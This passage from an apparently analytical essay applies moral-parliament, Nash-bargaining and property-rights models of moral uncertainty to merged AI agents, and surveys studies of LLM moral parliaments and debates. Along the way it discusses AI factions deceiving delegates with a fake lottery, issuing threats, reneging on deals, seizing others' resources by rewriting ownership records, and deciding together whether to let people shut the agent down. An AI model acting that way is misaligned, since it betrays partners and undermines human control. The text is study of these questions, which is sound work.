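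The example also shows a fault in the device. If the votes split 40, 30 and 30, the pie wins under the real rule, even though 60 delegates think it is wrong. Delegates who knew the real rule would unite behind one of the other dishes. Delegates who believe in the lottery have less reason to, because the pie's chance is 40% however the other 60 votes are divided. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* discusses the problem of votes with more than two options. One suggestion there is approval voting, in which a delegate can vote for several options. Another is to eliminate options one round at a time, with delegates who forget each round and think every vote is the only one.

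### How good must the compromise be?

Suppose a parliament has two factions, with 60 and 40 delegates. The majority's favourite option is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, written (1, 0), and the minority's favourite is worth (0, 1). If each faction votes for its favourite, the lottery is worth (0.6, 0.4) on average. A compromise worth (0.7, 0.7) is better for both, so all 100 delegates should vote for it. The device helps the minority here, because under the real rule the majority could have had its favourite, worth (1, 0), for certain.

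If the compromise is worth only (0.5, 0.5), the minority would still welcome it, but the majority refuses because it expects 0.6 from the lottery. Both factions then vote for their favourites. The minority thinks it has a 40% chance, but the majority's option wins and the minority gets nothing. So the device protects a minority only when the majority prefers some compromise to the lottery it expects.

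The device can also lead the majority into a bad deal. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.55 to each faction. The majority won't give up all its votes for that, but it could offer 40 of them, keep 20 for its favourite and ask the minority to put all 40 of its votes on the compromise. Both factions would expect to gain, because an 80% chance of the compromise and a 20% chance of the majority's favourite are worth 0.64 to the majority and 0.44 to the minority. But the compromise then wins outright with 80 votes, so the majority gets 0.55, less than the 0.6 it expected without a deal.

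The device has no effect when there is only one decision with two options. The larger faction then wins even if it has little at stake and the other has a great deal, just as under the favourite-theory rule. A participant in the polymath discussion proposed adding dummy bills, which the delegates would take seriously but nobody would carry out. Delegates for the theory with more at stake could then trade their votes on the dummy bills for votes on the real decision. The participant admitted that this was ugly, and it requires deceiving the delegates a second time.

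### Factions that can see the results

Applying the device to a merged agent is an inference, and the device could fail quickly because the factions would be able to work out the real rule from past votes. Suppose two factions hold 60% and 40% of the votes, oppose each other on 20 decisions, and see the majority win every time. Under a true lottery, the probability of that result is 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. A minority faction that initially saw a one in a thousand chance that the largest bloc always wins should now be about 96% sure of it.

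The factions can't tell from a unanimous vote which rule is in use, since a unanimous choice wins under either. The device would therefore fail soonest in an agent whose factions often couldn't agree on a compromise, which is where the minority needs it most.

The majority sees the same results, and what it learns from them matters more than what the minority learns. It would stop accepting 0.7 on any single decision, though it might still trade votes on decisions it cares less about for votes on those it cares more about.

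Hiding the results or erasing the factions' memories would interfere with vote trading, because a faction that has traded a vote today for a vote next month needs to remember the deal and check that the other side kept it. The consequences would also be hard to hide, since the factions would help to direct an AI that acts on their decisions. A faction built from a language model might even have been trained on Bostrom's blog post.

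The founders of a merged agent would also have to agree in advance on how it makes decisions, and each would want to inspect the code. A founder who expected to be in the minority would see that the lottery was fake, and would probably refuse to join unless the lottery became real or the founder got some other protection.

### What remains if the lottery is real

With a real lottery, the majority can actually lose. A faction with 40% of the votes could expect to win about eight of 20 contested decisions. There is also a theoretical reason for leaving something to chance. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes a principle of "Proportional Say", under which a theory's influence depends only on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses. This favours voting, but a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that a voting system without chance must make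 one voter a dictator if it respects unanimous preferences and never lets the choice between two options depend on a third.

In *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) measure a group's power by the chance of winning it can guarantee for its chosen option. Under plurality voting, any group with more than half the votes can guarantee 100%. Under a random ballot, a group with 40% of the votes can guarantee 40%. But they add that a random ballot gives voters no incentive to choose a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice.

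This seems to contradict Newberry and Ord, but the two papers make different assumptions about promises. Suppose the factions in the 60/40 example can't enforce a deal, and the compromise is worth (0.7, 0.7). On average, they would get these amounts, with the majority's listed first:

| | Minority votes for the compromise | Minority votes for its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority votes for the compromise** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.42, 0.82 |
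| **Majority votes for its favourite** | 0.88, 0.28 | 0.6, 0.4 |

Each faction does better by voting for its favourite, whatever the other does. The factions end up with 0.6 and 0.4, although both would prefer the compromise. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the lottery alone doesn't resolve it. Newberry and Ord's delegates reach the compromise only if they keep their promises.

A different ballot can help factions compromise. In a 2012 paper, Heitzig and Simmons proposed that each voter name both a possible consensus and a favourite. If everyone names the same consensus, it wins. Otherwise, the voters' favourites go into a lottery. A minority that breaks the deal gets 0.4 instead of the 0.7 it would get by keeping it, so it has no reason to defect. However, a single delegate who refuses to name the consensus can send the whole parliament back to the lottery.

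Heitzig and colleagues designed a method called Maximal Partial Consensus to deal with this. Voters rate every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means the voter approves the option if fewer than 30% of voters withhold approval. Once it is clear who approves what, someone draws a ballot at random. Of the options approved on that ballot, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

In the 60/40 parliament, all the delegates could give the compromise a rating of 1, meaning that they will approve it if everyone else does, and it would then be certain to win. If the minority withdraws its approval, the majority's approval lapses too, and the factions return to chances of 0.6 and 0.4. With higher ratings, a group's approval can stand even if a few delegates withhold theirs. For a case with three factions and a compromise that they all like well enough, Heitzig and colleagues prove that the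 factions can vote in a way that no faction or group of factions would gain by abandoning, which is close to a stable settlement for a single decision.

They also compared ten voting methods in almost three million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, average satisfaction was about 67% under plurality voting, 61% under Maximal Partial Consensus and 57% under a plain random ballot. The two fairer methods therefore satisfied voters a little less on average. Maximal Partial Consensus gave one option a 100% chance of winning in only about 19% of cases, so a lottery would often decide the outcome.

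A majority might never agree to such a rule. Heitzig and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 616 people, in groups of five, divided points worth real money. They played eight rounds under plurality voting and eight under Maximal Partial Consensus, then chose a method for two more. Only 32% chose Maximal Partial Consensus, although the researchers had calculated that it was in the interest of 44.8%. People whose position in the game put them in the majority more often were more likely to choose plurality voting, and so were people who found the new method difficult. Difficulty should matter less to AIs. But if one founder of a merged agent expected to hold most of the votes, it would have the same reason to insist on majority rule, and might have the power to get it.

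Heitzig and colleagues recommend these methods for frequent, minor decisions, where good and bad luck tend to even out. But a merged agent might decide only once what kind of successor to build. As a participant in the polymath discussion pointed out, a vote to build a successor that serves only some of the factions fixes the results of all later lotteries. A faction with 40% of the votes would then have a 40% chance of controlling everything afterwards, instead of a 40% chance in each decision. The participant thought that factions might agree in advance not to propose such successors. But some would probably refuse to sign, hoping to lock out their opponents first.

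### Parliaments of language models

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed an automated moral parliament in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Its AI delegates would negotiate and vote on behalf of different moral theories. Hendrycks imagined utilitarian delegates who want AIs to replace humanity and Kantian delegates who adamantly oppose this, and suggested that the two groups might still find a trade because they care about different aspects of the question.

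*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a design called the Automated Moral Parliament, whose delegates represent deontology (an ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models: a generator that answers a question from the theory's point of view, a modifier that edits every answer from the other delegates, and an evaluator that scores the answers from 0 to 1 after all the edits. In one example, 20 people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares, the utilitarian changes this to shares based on how many calories people say they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that people shouldn't lie about their needs.

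The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will decide. The system instead multiplies each theory's score by its credence, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. Unlike Bostrom's device, this involves no vote. It is closer to MEC, which Newberry and Ord compare to a voting system where voters score every option and the highest total wins. It also raises the problem of putting theories on a common scale, because the design assumes that 0.8 from the deontologist is worth as much as 0.8 from the utilitarian.

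The training might also destroy the belief in the lottery. The modifiers would learn by trial and error, receiving a bonus when their version of an answer gets the highest total score and also scores well enough by their own theory. The second condition is meant to stop a delegate from becoming a "people pleaser". But a model that receives a bonus for getting the highest total will learn to aim for it, regardless of any instructions about a lottery.

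Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators, using Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, and did not run a debate or a vote. They gave each model 40 example answers with scores for all three theories, then asked it to score 20 new answers and measured how far its scores were from those that people had chosen. As a baseline, they had the same models give each answer a single moral score, without any examples. Compared with this baseline, the error (a sum of squared differences) fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT, an average reduction of 57.3%.

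These figures don't show that a parliament makes better judgements. The models in the comparison had no examples to learn from, and a single number can't match three different targets. A single number could still have come closer, because using the average of the three human scores for each test answer as the score for every theory gives an error of about 2.8, lower than any of the three models achieved. The examples may explain most of the improvement.

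More recent experiments do have models talk to one another. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports debates of up to four rounds between pairs of models on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66.1% of the dilemmas and still disagreed at the end on 9.4%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still disagreed at the end on 17.4%. These models are now well over a year old, but a larger problem with treating the results as evidence about compromise is that the models reached agreement by changing their verdicts. A delegate who compromises still prefers its own option but accepts another to avoid a worse outcome.

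Discussion can also favour one theory. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) compared the judgements six models made alone with those they made after a group discussion. They told the groups to reach a consensus on how acceptable a decision was, then asked each model for a private score. The groups became more willing to accept harming someone to benefit a larger number of people. If the same happened in a moral parliament, utilitarianism would gain influence beyond its share of the seats, even if it won no votes through trading.

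Delegates built from one model may not disagree much to begin with. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports that language models asked to judge policies from different value perspectives tend to converge on the same option whatever values they are assigned. The paper covers 120 deliberations on two policy questions. On one, about child welfare, using a different small model for each perspective reduced the concentration of first choices on one option from 70.9% to 46.1%. Some of the agreement in a parliament of identical models could therefore come from the model they share. The choice of delegates matters even when it doesn't change the result. In ADEPT, a simulated ethics panel described in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, replacing two of the characters changed the arguments and alliances but not the final policy.

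None of these studies tests whether delegates compromise when they believe a lottery will decide the vote. In the debates on everyday dilemmas and in Keshmirian and colleagues' discussions, the models were trying to agree and took each case separately, so they couldn't give way on one in return for support on another. *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* describes a set-up nearer to a parliament, in which models vote privately on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare and then discuss their votes. But the discussion continues until they all agree or no model changes its position. A direct test would give delegates with opposed goals a long series of linked decisions, let them trade votes, and show them every result. Some delegates would face a real lottery and others a fake one. If the reasoning about merged agents is right, both groups would begin by offering compromises, but the majority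 in the fake-lottery group would stop offering them after a couple of dozen contested votes.

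## What do factions agree on if they bargain instead of vote?

A voting lottery gives factions a reason to compromise, but it doesn't determine which compromise they should choose when several would suit everyone better than the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the factions' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

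### The Nash formula

The model needs a set of options, a utility function for each moral theory, the agent's credence in each theory, and a disagreement point, which is what each theory would get if the bargaining failed. The options include lotteries over other options. With two theories, the agent chooses the option *a* that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁(a) is the value of option a according to the first theory, d₁ is the value that theory gives to disagreement, and p₁ is the agent's credence in the theory. The formula raises each theory's gain over disagreement to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. Options that are worse than disagreement for either theory don't count.

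In the earlier 60/40 example, the favourites are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a compromise is worth (0.7, 0.7). If disagreement is worth (0, 0), each favourite scores zero because one theory gains nothing from it. A lottery that gives the favourites chances of 60% and 40% scores 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4, or about 0.51. The compromise scores highest, at 0.7.

The compromise wins at any credence in the first theory from 0.3 to 0.7. Mixing in a 1% chance of the first theory's favourite raises that theory's gain from 0.7 to 0.703, or about 0.43%, and cuts the other theory's gain by 1%. Each percentage is weighted by the credence in the theory it affects, so the change is worthwhile only if 0.43 × p₁ is larger than 1 − p₁, which requires p₁ to be above 0.7. At a credence of 0.8, the best option is a lottery with a one-third chance of the first theory's favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise.

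Using credences as exponents solves the counting problem that made the favourite-theory rule fail. If someone splits a theory held at 60% into two identical versions held at 30% each, the formula multiplies x^0.3 by x^0.3, which is still x^0.6. The formula also needs no common scale, because multiplying one theory's utilities by ten multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the winner stays the same.

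A merged agent has no credences to use as exponents. The obvious substitute is Nash's original version, which makes all the exponents equal and accounts for differences in power through the disagreement point. For example, war would give the paperclip AI a 30% chance of winning and the staple AI a 50% chance. A coin toss weighted 40 to 60 raises each AI's chance by ten percentage points. That toss is the Nash solution because it divides the gain equally.

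### What counts as disagreement?

For those two AIs, disagreement means a war whose odds they can try to estimate. For moral theories, the modeller has to choose a disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three kinds. It could be the worst available outcome by each theory's own standard, even if no single option is the worst for all of them. It could be the random dictator lottery, in which each theory's chance of being picked equals the credence in it. Or it could be some outside default, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

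The choice of disagreement point matters even in the simple example above. With credences of 60% and 40%, the random dictator lottery is worth 0.6 to the larger theory and 0.4 to the smaller one. If that lottery is the disagreement point, choosing the compromise for certain gives the larger theory a gain of only 0.1 and the smaller one a gain of 0.3. The formula therefore shifts some of the benefit to the larger theory by choosing the compromise with a probability of about 88% and the larger theory's favourite with a probability of 12%, which is worth about 0.74 to the larger theory and 0.61 to the smaller one. If the disagreement point is instead an outside default that happens to be the larger theory's favourite, that theory has nothing to gain from any deal, so the default stays.

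Taking the worst outcomes as the disagreement point has an odder consequence. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker called Abdullah is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He receives four applications:

| Application | All-species view | Humans-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
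| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects people and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals in search of a migraine drug | −50 | 0 |

The leaflets are better than the rat study on one view and no worse on the other, so the rat study is not a serious option. But including it can still change which option wins. Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal, so that unweighted products rank the options correctly. Without the rat study, the worst outcomes are worth (10, 0), and the disease project wins with a score of 5 × 9 = 45, while the other two options score zero. With the rat study, the worst outcomes are worth (−50, 0), and the cash wins with a score of 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project.

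Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the rat study should make no difference, and point out that the modeller can ensure this by taking the worst outcomes only from Pareto optimal options. That works for Abdullah. But in a merged agent that used the simpler rule, a faction that benefited from a terrible option could propose one on purpose. The humans-only side did better here because someone had put an option on the agenda that was dreadful for the other side, which is very close to a threat.

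Threats can work under any version of the formula if they move the disagreement point. Suppose the staple AI could arrange for a war to leave the paperclip AI with a 10% chance instead of 30%, while its own chance stayed at 50%. The Nash solution would move from 40 for the paperclip AI and 60 for the staple AI to 30 and 70. The staple AI would gain ten points by making the threatened war more destructive, even though no war takes place.

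For the same reason, the formula does not completely rule out fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 1% credence favors one option and a theory with 99% favors another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if disagreement is no worse for the 1% theory than giving in, that theory gets its way entirely when the 99% theory would lose more than 99 times as much from disagreement as from giving in. A moral philosopher can avoid this by choosing a different disagreement point. The founders of a merged AI can't choose how badly a war would go for each of them, so a small founder that could do enormous damage might get a very favorable deal.

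### The logarithm and the weighted coin

Maximising the product gives the same result as maximising the average logarithm of the gains, weighted by credence:

p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a) − d₂)

The logarithm rises more and more slowly as a gain grows, so doubling a small gain adds as much as doubling a large one. It also falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so if some option gives every theory something, no theory with any credence is left with nothing. These two properties create the preference for compromise. MEC averages the values themselves, so a large enough gain for one theory can make up for another getting nothing.

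Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the difference with two equally likely states of the world and two theories held at 50% each. Option A is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in one state, and the reverse in the other. Option B is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in both states. On average, A is therefore worth 1.5 to each theory, while B is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second. If the theories' scales match, MEC ranks the options equally, because both average 1.5 overall. If the disagreement point is zero for both theories, A's Nash product is the square root of 1.5 × 1.5, or 1.5, and B's is the square root of 2 × 1, or about 1.41, so A ranks higher under Nash bargaining. The 2019 preprint gives the products as 0.58 and 0.5, but those are the means of the base-2 logarithms of the theories' average values, which produce the same ranking.

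The preference for compromise seems attractive when someone is deciding where to give money. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Many people would divide the money 60/40, but MEC usually doesn't recommend this. If each theory rates a dollar to its own cause as five times as good as a dollar to the other, and the theories' values are on the same scale, then giving *h*% to health has an expected value of 260 + 0.8*h*. That is highest when *h* is 100, so climate gets nothing. MEC can recommend a split if the returns to giving diminish, but it would be a coincidence if that split were 60/40.

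If both theories value money for their causes linearly, the Nash formula produces a 60/40 split, whether the disagreement point is the worst outcomes or the random dictator lottery. But it rates a weighted coin toss just as highly, where the donor sends everything to health with a probability of 60% or everything to climate with a probability of 40%. The formula uses only what each theory gets on average, which is the same for the toss and the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who feel drawn to splitting their donations would be equally happy to toss the coin. They conclude that the formula doesn't really capture the appeal of splitting, and that MEC handles the case better.

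One defence is that if thousands of donors tossed such coins, about 60% of their combined money would go to health anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors, and that we should first settle what one uncertain person should do. Lloyd isn't sure he shares their intuition against the coin.

For a merged agent, the coin toss and the split seem importantly different, because a split leaves both factions with something to lose if the arrangement breaks down. The loser of a toss has nothing to lose, so if it still controls any part of the agent, it has the incentive to renege that Ngo worried about.

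In the preprint, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, the one that gives every theory's scores the same spread. They objected to the coin, and also to the fact that the result can depend on whether the agent settles its decisions separately or together, as in their example of Jenny, who has two choices to make. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they described it as an open question which approach is better.

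### Giving each theory its own money

The donor might get a 60/40 split more directly by giving the health theory 60% of the money. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, proposes dividing a person's money and time among sub-agents in proportion to credence. Each sub-agent is certain of one moral theory and can spend its share or trade with the others. Lloyd developed a similar idea in more detail, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, combine it with the Nash formula. They compare their model to a marketplace instead of a parliament. The disagreement point is now what happens if each theory's representative spends its own share as it likes, and representatives trade only if both prefer the result to that outcome. They use equal exponents because the credences have already determined each theory's share.

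In the donor's case, the health representative wants its 60% of the money to go to health, and the climate representative wants its 40% to go to climate. Neither can offer the other a better deal, so the money is split 60/40 without a coin flip.

Lloyd argues that ownership also treats cautious theories more fairly. Suppose the health theory's utility is the square root of its share of the money, so that it values a guaranteed 36% as highly as a 60% chance of all of it, while the climate theory still values money linearly. With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the formula maximises 0.6 × ½ log *h* + 0.4 log(1 − *h*), where *h* is now health's share as a fraction, and health gets 0.3/0.7 of the money, or 43%. With the random dictator lottery it gets about 50%, because its representative will give up money to avoid the risk of ending up with none. Under ownership it gets 60%. Lloyd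 sees no reason why a theory should lose money because of its attitude to risk. That seems right for moral theories, but a cautious founder of a merged AI might settle for 50%, because the risk it faces if the talks fail is real.

Trade matters when the theories' projects interfere with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is equally torn between a total utilitarianism that favours creating happy people and an anti-natalism on which creating people is seriously wrong. The utilitarian representative would fund a fertility programme and the anti-natalist representative a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Malaria bed nets have some value on both theories. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The utilitarian value is 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*, and the anti-natalist value is −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*.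 If each representative spends half the money on its own programme, both values are zero. If they agree to spend everything on malaria, which is the Nash solution, both values are 3.

If the shares are unequal, the smaller side gets a worse deal. With a 60/40 division, the formula allocates about 88% to malaria and 12% to fertility. Plant suggests that a sub-agent with £1,000 might not bother to compromise with an opponent that has £1, and would let the opponent undo a little of its work. The larger sub-agent might well refuse to put all its money into the compromise, but on Jane's numbers it would still gain by diverting £1 to malaria if its opponent did the same, because those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

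Representatives can trade time as well as money. In Lloyd's example, Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. If the climate theory mostly needs researchers and the health theory mostly needs donations, the climate representative can buy some of the health representative's share of her working hours. Kathleen then does more climate research than her credence in the climate theory alone would suggest, and gives all her money to health. If climate research has to be a full-time career and the climate representative can't afford all her hours, Kathleen takes a well-paid job and divides her donations in proportion to her credences.

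What a party gives up for those hours depends on the bargaining rule, and the Nash formula works only for theories that rank gambles by their average value. Lloyd therefore uses a rule that needs only each party's ranking of the possible agreements. The rule picks the agreement whose lowest position in any party's ranking is as high as possible, choosing only from Pareto-optimal agreements that everyone prefers to disagreement. If three parties rank agreements in the orders XYZ, ZYX and YXZ, the rule picks Y, because no party ranks it last.

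Ownership also limits fanaticism, much as the allocation of seats does in a parliament, because a theory with a thousandth of the credence gets only a thousandth of the money. Plant considers someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have. This person seems to be under pressure to give away nearly everything they can spare under MEC, but only about 10% under internal bargaining.

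### Why should credence buy resources?

The weak point is the first step, which turns a credence of 60% into a right to 60% of the money. This looks more like the conclusion the model should support than a premise it can start from. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that they build in proportionality as the default, so the marketplace can't serve as independent evidence for splitting one's donations. It can still show how someone who already finds the split attractive should deal with cases like Jane's.

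Proportional splitting isn't a sensible response to uncertainty in general, either. Lloyd mentions research on savers whose pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund. Many put four fifths of their money in bonds, while similar savers who are offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four fifths in stocks. Lloyd accepts that this is probably irrational, but reports that his intuition in favour of splitting between moral theories survives reflection much better. He also argues that moral uncertainty resembles the problem of scarcity in economics, which societies often solve with property and trade. The analogy helps explain the trading, but not why credence should determine the initial shares, since people in an economy own things because they made, bought or inherited them.

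This objection is much weaker in a merger. A founder that contributed 60% of the computers owned them before the merger, and could have refused to join unless its faction kept 60% of the resources. Plant, Lloyd and Kaczmarek write about moral theories, so applying the marketplace model to merged AIs is an inference, but in this respect it may fit them better than it fits the donor.

### Decisions that can't be divided

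Money is easy to divide, but many decisions are not. For these, Lloyd and Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory, and let them make contracts before the draw. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, ten giraffes and twenty canaries are trapped in separate shafts of a flooding mine. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. You are equally torn between counting a canary's life the same as a giraffe's and counting it as a quarter as much. If the representatives rely on the draw, they can expect 15 and 7.5, measured in giraffe lives. If they agree to block neither shaft, they get 18 and 9, so they agree. (The paper has 16 and 8, apparently an arithmetical slip, but the agreement is the same.)

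If no deal is possible, the random draw decides, which can be hard to accept. Someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that this would violate his rights, would have a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

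In their alternative, the representatives bargain as if the draw were real, and the agent then takes whichever option was most likely to win. This keeps the man by the track safe. But Bostrom's device relies on the same pretense, and the factions of a merged AI could again realize that the draw isn't real.

Plant argues that when a decision can't be divided, a stronger sub-agent usually does better to give way in return for a favour than to overpower a weaker one. The weaker one still has its share of the person's money and time, and can refuse to cooperate later when the stronger one needs something from it. This gives even a small faction some protection, as long as the agent will face more decisions and the small faction keeps something the others want.

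### Would ownership keep the peace?

With a shared pot, the factions have to agree before any of them can spend anything. A new option, or a change in what would happen without a deal, can alter the Nash solution for the whole pot, and at least one faction will then want to renegotiate. With separate shares, the health faction can fund health without the climate faction's agreement. If the factions fail to agree, they lose the gains from trade but can still spend their own shares. Separate ownership removes many of the occasions for reopening a bargain, which is probably the best reason for founders to prefer it to a single pot.

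Separate shares would also leave the factions with less. Alice and Bob, who each controlled half of an AI's resources, got an average of five cakes each instead of the six they would have had if the AI had always used everything where it was most productive. They could recover the sixth cake by contract, but each would have to hand over their half in some situations and trust the other to do the same later, so the trade would again depend on a promise that someone might want to break. Dai has also asked whether theories should honour trades they made before the agent knew how much was at stake.

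The factions could also use their shares to threaten each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that without a deal, each representative spends its share as its own theory recommends. But a real faction might threaten to spend part of its share on something another faction hated, and demand payment for stopping. The rules of ownership could forbid this, but someone would have to distinguish a threat from a project the faction sincerely valued. In Jane's case, for example, a representative funding contraception out of conviction would look the same from outside as one funding it in order to be paid to stop.

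Even if the factions divided a merged agent's resources, they would still share some of its most important decisions. They could run different projects on different computers, but they would have to decide together whether the agent should fight a rival, let people shut it down or build a successor. They would also depend on the same system to enforce their property rights. In a country, courts and police enforce these rights, and the owners of most property do not control them. Inside a merged agent, the factions might control enforcement themselves, and any group of them that could rewrite the ownership records would gain by taking the others' shares. Unless the founders could protect the records from such a group, dividing the resources would not produce a stable settlement.

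## Should the factions settle each decision separately or all at once?

What factions agree on can depend on whether they take their shared decisions one at a time or as a package. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the case of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. The utilitarian delegates slightly prefer killing the one person, but they care far more about giving the money to extinction risk. The common-sense delegates slightly prefer helping the homeless, but they care far more about not killing. The combinations have these values, with the utilitarian one first:

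| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose the delegates bargain over the money alone, and each side gets its worst outcome if they disagree. If the money goes to extinction risk with probability *p*, the utilitarians gain 19*p* and the common-sense delegates gain 1 − *p*. With equal credences, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product, 19*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks when *p* is one half. The factor of 19 doesn't move the peak, so Jenny tosses a fair coin despite the difference in stakes. The same reasoning leads to a second coin toss over the lives. The four combinations are then equally likely, and their average payoff is (0, 0). One time in four, Jenny kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, so both sides lose on the issue they care about most.

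If the delegates bargain over both choices together, they can exchange concessions. Letting the two die and giving the money to extinction risk is worth 9 to each side, close to the best either could hope for. If disagreement is worth −10 to each side, the Nash formula selects this package at any credence in utilitarianism from 5% to 95%. At 90%, settling each choice with a coin weighted 90 to 10 would be worth 8 to the utilitarians and −8 to the common-sense delegates on average, so even the utilitarians do better with the package.

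Under MEC, Jenny gets the same answer whether she settles the two choices separately or together, because the choices are separable, meaning that each theory's value for a combination is the sum of its values for the two parts. If the two theories' scales match, giving the money to extinction risk gains 19 on one theory and loses 1 on the other, and refusing to kill does the reverse, so she chooses the (9, 9) package.

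It also works only if Jenny uses the same scales for every choice. If she rescaled the theories each time to give them equal spreads over the options in front of her, the 19 and the 1 would both become 1. MEC would then be indifferent on both choices, which is no better than tossing coins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's preferred version of MEC equalises the theories' spreads, so it would have to measure them over a wide range of choices to keep its advantage here.

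### How much should one decision cover?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody could use a description of Jenny's situation that covered every choice she will ever make, so she needs a narrower one. No narrower description has special status, so they think a usable theory should give much the same answer on many of them. Nash bargaining fails this test, and Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that the objection is relevant to their marketplace model too.

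Newberry and Ord describe a similar dilemma for the moral parliament. Kira's parliament could decide on one dinner, on dinners in general, or on everything she will ever do. If it takes narrow decisions separately, it misses trades in which one side gives way on something it hardly cares about in return for getting its way later. It may then make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another available series. Bundling more decisions reduces the problem, and deciding everything at once would remove it, but Newberry and Ord consider that intractable. Twenty yes-or-no choices have about a million combinations, and a hundred have more than 10^30.

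They recommend common sense, which means convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear. That is reasonable advice for a person, but it doesn't help Jenny, because each of her choices would qualify on its own. It would probably help a merged agent even less, though applying the dilemma to such an agent is an inference. The agent's factions would have to agree on which choices to bundle, and a faction that could settle both choices its own way would have no reason to accept a package.

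When the choices are separable, the factions can make an omnibus decision without comparing every combination. The best package maximises some weighted sum of the factions' utilities, and that sum splits into one part for each choice. Once the factions have the right weights, they can therefore settle each choice separately and still arrive at the best package. With equal weights, Jenny's delegates would compare 19 with 1 on each choice and reach (9, 9). A compromise utility function is in effect an omnibus decision that the founders have made in advance. The hard part is choosing the weights, because a weight's value to a founder depends on which decisions the agent will face.

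Another difficulty arises if Jenny's choices come a year apart. A parliament that starts afresh for each choice can't arrange the swap, so it misses a Pareto improvement. A single plan for both years could include the swap, but Jenny may read some moral philosophy in between and change her credences. If her credence in common-sense morality rises to 80%, the utilitarians will have only 20 of the 100 seats and can't deliver the 50 votes they promised. The plan therefore needs a branch for every way her credences might change, with a probability for each.

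It is unclear whose probabilities the representatives should use. In an online comment on internal bargaining, Lloyd imagines an oracle who will reveal the correct moral theory for a small fee. If the representatives of two equally credible theories each see an even chance of losing, they may both be unwilling to pay, although the decision-maker clearly should. Lloyd replies that a representative is by definition certain of its own theory, so each would expect to win and gladly pay. By the same logic, both should accept a plan that gives all the influence to whichever theory the oracle names.

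Real moral arguments are much less decisive than an oracle. To write the plan, Jenny's delegates would need to say how likely she is to find a given book persuasive if utilitarianism is true, and I doubt anyone can put a sensible number on that. A merged agent has less of this problem because ethical arguments wouldn't change its factions' weights, though its plan would still have to allow for new factual information.

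### Votes that go round in a circle

Separate votes can go wrong even when nobody has a swap to offer. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equally credible theories and three options:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | A | B | C |
| **Second** | B | C | A |
| **Worst** | C | A | B |

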